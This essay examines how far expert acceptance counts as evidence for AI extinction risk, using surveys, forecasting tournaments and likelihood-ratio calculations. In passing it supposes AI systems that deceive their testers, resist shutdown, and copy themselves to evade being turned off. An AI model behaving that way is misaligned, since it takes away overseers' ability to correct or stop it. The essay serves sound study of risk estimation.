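In 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to develop modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites the statement and adds that a fast-growing number of research leaders think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is feasible within decades or even years.

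By 2026 the debate had turned to how fast companies should develop AI, the subject of the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. But people can want slower development whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or at 50%, so a list of signatures is weak evidence about that chance.

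Surveys measure researchers' probability estimates directly. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The median was also 5% in their smaller 2016 survey, so the typical researcher's estimate did not rise even though public warnings became much more common between the two surveys.

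Other experts give lower figures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median estimate among superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, was 0.38%.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the extinction claim and doubts that large language models can lead to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has similar doubts about language models but still wants strict regulation of AI.

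Many relevant experts treat AI risk as a serious possibility, but the surveys don't show that most of them think a catastrophe is likely.

### Deserving precaution and being likely

*Big bang, low bar* argues that the bar for taking such a grave risk seriously should be low. That is sensible policy, but it makes acceptance weaker evidence. Experts who support precautions against any catastrophe with a 1% chance will support them against many that would never have happened.

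Suppose there are 100 true warnings and 100 false ones. If experts call 50 of the true warnings and 5 of the false ones likely, that judgement has a likelihood ratio of 10. If they say 95 of the true warnings and 60 of the false ones deserve precautions, that judgement has a ratio of only about 1.6. Signing the 2023 statement on AI risk is closer to the second judgement.

Dismissals are ambiguous too. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that when philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they think the probability is negligible or think we should ignore the risk even if it isn't. A dismissal is evidence about the probability only if it reflects the first view.

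We don't yet know whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and even a safe century would be weak evidence about whose estimate of the risk was better. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the 2022 results, asks whether people who said 3% or those who said 0.4% would have been right if humanity reached 2100. Survival would have had a 97% chance on the first estimate and 99.6% on the second, so it would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03 (calculated).

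To assign a likelihood ratio, we need a more definite claim than "AI could cause a catastrophe". One candidate is that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 unless people take further precautions. If people take those precautions, nobody will observe what would have happened without them. We therefore have to estimate *a* and *b* from other ideas.

### Hypothesis, warning or movement?

AI risk resembles a scientific hypothesis in that researchers can test some of its premises, such as whether AI systems deceive their testers or resist being shut down. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper that analyses debates on a popular podcast, traces the disagreement about existential risk mainly to beliefs about what would cause what, some of which experiments could settle. But nobody can safely run a trial in which humanity loses control of a system more capable than humans.

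Acceptance of a premise that experts can test is much better evidence for the premise than for a catastrophe that requires it. Suppose the catastrophe has a 5% chance if the premise is true and cannot happen otherwise. If acceptance raises the premise's probability from 50% to 95%, the chance of catastrophe rises only from 2.5% to 4.75%.

Warnings about AI risk resemble other warnings of harm in that acting on them might prevent the harm. Many also come from researchers at recognised institutions, the kind of source whose warnings were more often right in Mazur's study. But toxicologists could feed cyclamate to rats, and doctors could count thalidomide's victims. No comparable experiment exists for human extinction, and the historical record can't include one because nobody would be left to observe it (an observation selection effect). The sources' interests also differ, since the makers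 of CFCs defended their products for years, whereas the heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement.

Like a social movement, the claim about AI risk has donors, campaigners and a close-knit community behind it. When Open Philanthropy chose AI safety, some of its staff thought that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation could reliably anticipate breakthroughs. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, effective altruists relied mainly on entrepreneurial intuition to judge how urgent and important the problem was. If the claim spread mostly through funding and organisation, its spread would be little evidence that it is true. But Grace and colleagues selected survey respondents for their publications, not for belonging to a movement, and many of them also gave the risk a substantial probability.

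AI risk fits all three classes in part, so the mixture formula for several classes is only a rough guide to it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against any reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction is so unlike past events that we can't use any reference class to estimate its probability. They concede that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

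Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones because size and frequency are physically related. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI, so they regard the published probabilities as guesses.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that telling from their scores which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Experts who systematically exaggerate very small risks could therefore have excellent records on ordinary questions. For the same reason, *b* for ordinary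 scientific claims may be a poor guide to *b* for warnings of extinction.

This is a strong argument against precise figures, but it does not show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented on the essay that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident in that claim either.

Their objection is also mainly to reference classes of outcomes. To judge acceptance as evidence, we need a class of ideas that experts came to accept, and history contains many of those. But few closely resemble AI risk, so any likelihood ratio borrowed from them needs a wide margin of error.

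### Freitas-Groff's six classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a document for Open Philanthropy, Freitas-Groff (2023) uses reference classes as starting points that forecasters can adjust. For each class, he estimates the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, the share of humanity's resources it would control, or both. He calculates the figures below from historical data and his own judgements.

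| Reference class | Chance of extinction, weighted mean | Share of resources controlled, weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defects in consumer products | 2.3% | – |

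Freitas-Groff, who describes his weights in words, gives the most weight to the arrival of a more intelligent species, followed by known extinction threats, and far less to the other four classes. His overall estimate for extinction is about 4% using an arithmetic mean and about 0.03% using a geometric mean, a difference of more than a hundredfold (calculated). Very small values pull the geometric mean down much further. His overall estimates for the share of resources that AI would control are closer together, at 16% and 26%.

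Choices made within a reference class can greatly change the estimate, as the species class shows. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% chance of extinction. But Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that has caused extinctions. Averaging over the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and averaging over 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

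An estimate based on earlier inventions depends heavily on the statistical prior, because none of them has caused human extinction. His rule gives a chance of extinction of 0.5 / (*n* + 1) after *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions. The chance is 6.25% if only 7 past inventions count as threatening and 0.61% if 81 do (both calculated).

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the analogy with animal extinction, among others, but the two sides are partly answering different questions. Species data may help predict what a more capable being would do to those around it, but not whether anyone will build one. Freitas-Groff calls his figures rough and notes how much the case for a high risk depends on what humans did to other animals.

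All of his classes concern outcomes, not acceptance, so they could supply a probability to start from but not a likelihood ratio.

### Arguing from coffee

A popular argument against AI risk starts with a single failed warning. People once feared coffee, or overpopulation, or global cooling, and nothing terrible happened, so the people who fear AI must be wrong as well. The obvious objection is that anyone can answer with tobacco, leaded petrol or another danger that people took too lightly. (Even coffee is a doubtful case. Some rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and some revolutionaries did organise in them.)

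How much we can learn from one failed warning depends on how someone found it. Suppose either 20% or 80% of warnings are true, and we don't know which. A warning picked at random is four times as likely to be false if 20% are true as it is if 80% are, so one random false alarm would be evidence that warnings are usually wrong. Someone who went looking for a false alarm would have found one in either case, so that example has a likelihood ratio of 1.

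People who worry about AI make the same mistake when they cite Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story only illustrates the well-known fact that a great physicist can be wrong about what is impossible.

The sceptics' best reply is to treat coffee as one example of a pattern of false warnings, and to support that pattern with better cases. The coffee case is not evidence of how often modern experts accept false warnings. The cyclamate ban, the swine flu campaign of 1976 and the sterilisation laws are more relevant, because governments or leading scientists accepted the claims behind them, but these cases are also hand-picked. Lawless's list of public alarms was not compiled to favour either side, and 13 of the 31 health warnings on it proved false. That is a reason to be cautious about new warnings, but not to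 assume they are all wrong.

### How sceptical and concerned forecasters used base rates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about AI risk. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about the risk, for eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debate. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

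The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

The two groups started from different base rates. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Neither group could show from the historical record alone that its base rate was the right one. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

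The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed about much of what would come between today's systems and a catastrophe. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Wider acceptance that powerful AI is coming would therefore not have brought their estimates of catastrophe together.

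One commenter on the results thought it significant that the arguments had not persuaded people chosen for their forecasting records. This is a fair point against the arguments, since the sceptics had studied them at length. But later evidence counts against the superforecasters' judgement of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the domain experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

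Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, whose summary is machine-written, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%. If those were the probabilities for a single advance, its happening would favour the experts by a factor of about 2.5 (calculated). This is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of progress, but it is weaker support for their estimates of catastrophe, which also depend on what powerful systems would do and how people would respond.

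### Counting the same evidence twice

When a second expert agrees with a first, the agreement may add nothing. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once the guru has spoken, his followers will agree with him whether he is right or wrong. Their agreement is new evidence only if it meets this condition:

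**P(second expert agrees | first expert agrees, claim true) > P(second expert agrees | first expert agrees, claim false)**

Suppose one expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Twenty independent endorsements of that strength would multiply the odds by about 3,300. If 19 of the 20 experts simply followed the first, all 20 endorsements would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

People's concerns about AI risk are not fully independent. Bostrom's book and an open letter influenced Karnofsky, and the organisation he helped to lead then funded work on AI safety. It also funded the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, and its staff recommended some of the participants who were concerned about AI risk. These people may still have weighed the arguments for themselves, but we can't multiply the likelihood ratios for their endorsements as if each person had reached the view alone.

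The same reasoning applies to a reader and the experts. Suppose striking evidence appears, such as an AI system that copies itself and evades attempts to turn it off. The evidence convinces many experts, and the reader hears about it too. In the next table, experts accept a claim only if such evidence has appeared.

| | 100 true claims | 100 false claims | Likelihood ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
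| Claims for which striking evidence appears (assumed) | 80 | 12 | 6.7 |
| Claims that experts accept (assumed) | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Share accepted among claims with the evidence (calculated) | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |

Someone who knows only that experts have accepted the claim should multiply its odds by 10. Someone who has already taken the shared evidence into account has multiplied them by 6.7, and should multiply them by only another 1.5, for a total of about 10. The 1.5 reflects what the experts know beyond the shared evidence, such as unpublished tests or reasons to think the incident did not result from a badly designed experiment.

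Suppose the reader starts at 2%. The evidence raises the probability to 12%, and the experts' acceptance then raises it to 17%. A reader who multiplied the odds by 6.7 for the evidence and again by 10 for the acceptance would count the evidence twice and reach 58%. If the experts saw the same evidence and did not accept the claim, the probability should fall from 12% to about 6% (all calculated).

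A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is only an illustration. The right ratio would be higher for a reader who had seen only a headline and lower for one who had studied the technical reports. It could also be below 1 if experts who know more than the reader were more likely to accept false claims of this kind than true ones.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the most informative questions for each group of forecasters in the collaboration was whether its own peers would change their minds. The median concerned participant would have lowered an estimate of 25% to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs by 2030. That would divide the odds by about 5 (calculated). But the researchers would probably change their minds because of some new discovery, which the participants would also hear about. Anyone who had already lowered an estimate because of the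 discovery should not also divide the odds by 5 because the researchers changed their minds.

### Commercial and reputational motives

People may also accept or reject AI risk for reasons unrelated to whether it is real. A *Nature* editorial claimed that the image of all-powerful AI benefits technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. *Big bang, low bar* replies that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss the concerns of scientists such as Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, with the certainty required. Both could be right, since a company may benefit from a warning that independent scientists have good reasons to give.

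Reputation can encourage acceptance too. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high estimate of the probability of doom has become a way to signal commitment within the AI safety community. They also point out that people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone unsure of a tiny probability has a reason to report a higher one.

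Other motives discourage people from warning about AI. Companies may lose money if governments restrict their products, employees may own shares, and scientists may not want colleagues to associate them with science fiction. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. A warning that harms the speaker's finances or reputation is better evidence than one that brings in investors, because fewer people would give it insincerely.

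A motive to join in lowers the ratio, which makes acceptance weaker evidence for a claim. Suppose that without either kind of motive, experts would accept 60% of true claims (*a*) and 6% of false ones (*b*), so the ratio is 10. If a fifth of the experts who would otherwise reject a claim are persuaded to accept it, whether or not it is true, *a* rises to 68% and *b* to about 25%, and the ratio falls to 2.7. If a motive to stay quiet instead silences half of the experts who would otherwise accept the claim, *a* falls to 30% and *b* to 3%. The ratio is still 10, but silence becomes weaker evidence against the claim. The starting rates and the sizes of both effects are assumed, and the calculation treats each expert's acceptance separately.

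### From a ratio to an estimate

The next table applies two illustrative ratios to median forecasts from 2022 and 2023. The superforecasters and AI experts forecast extinction by 2100, while the sceptical and concerned groups forecast existential catastrophe, which also included a permanent collapse of civilisation.

| Starting estimate (measured) | After a ratio of 1.5 (calculated) | After a ratio of 10 (calculated) |
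|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group: 0.12% | 0.18% | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% | 0.57% | 3.7% |
| AI experts: 3% | 4.4% | 24% |
| Concerned group: 20% | 27% | 71% |

If acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it hardly narrows the disagreement, because moving the sceptical group's median to the concerned group's would take a ratio of about 200 (calculated). The forecasters already knew about some of the acceptance when they made their estimates, so they should update only on what has changed since then. No study has measured the ratio for AI risk, but for someone who has followed the evidence closely, a small one such as 1.5 is easier to defend than 10.

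Acceptance can also lower the chance of catastrophe by making people more careful. Six of the 11 concerned participants reduced their estimates during the collaboration, and three of them cited society's response to the danger. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public concern had grown and leading figures had signed a statement.

These effects can offset each other. If acceptance raises a forecaster's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe without further precautions from 20% to 27%, but we assume it also leads to precautions that prevent a third of such catastrophes, the probability with those precautions is about 18%. The forecaster can therefore become more convinced by the warning and still lower the forecast.
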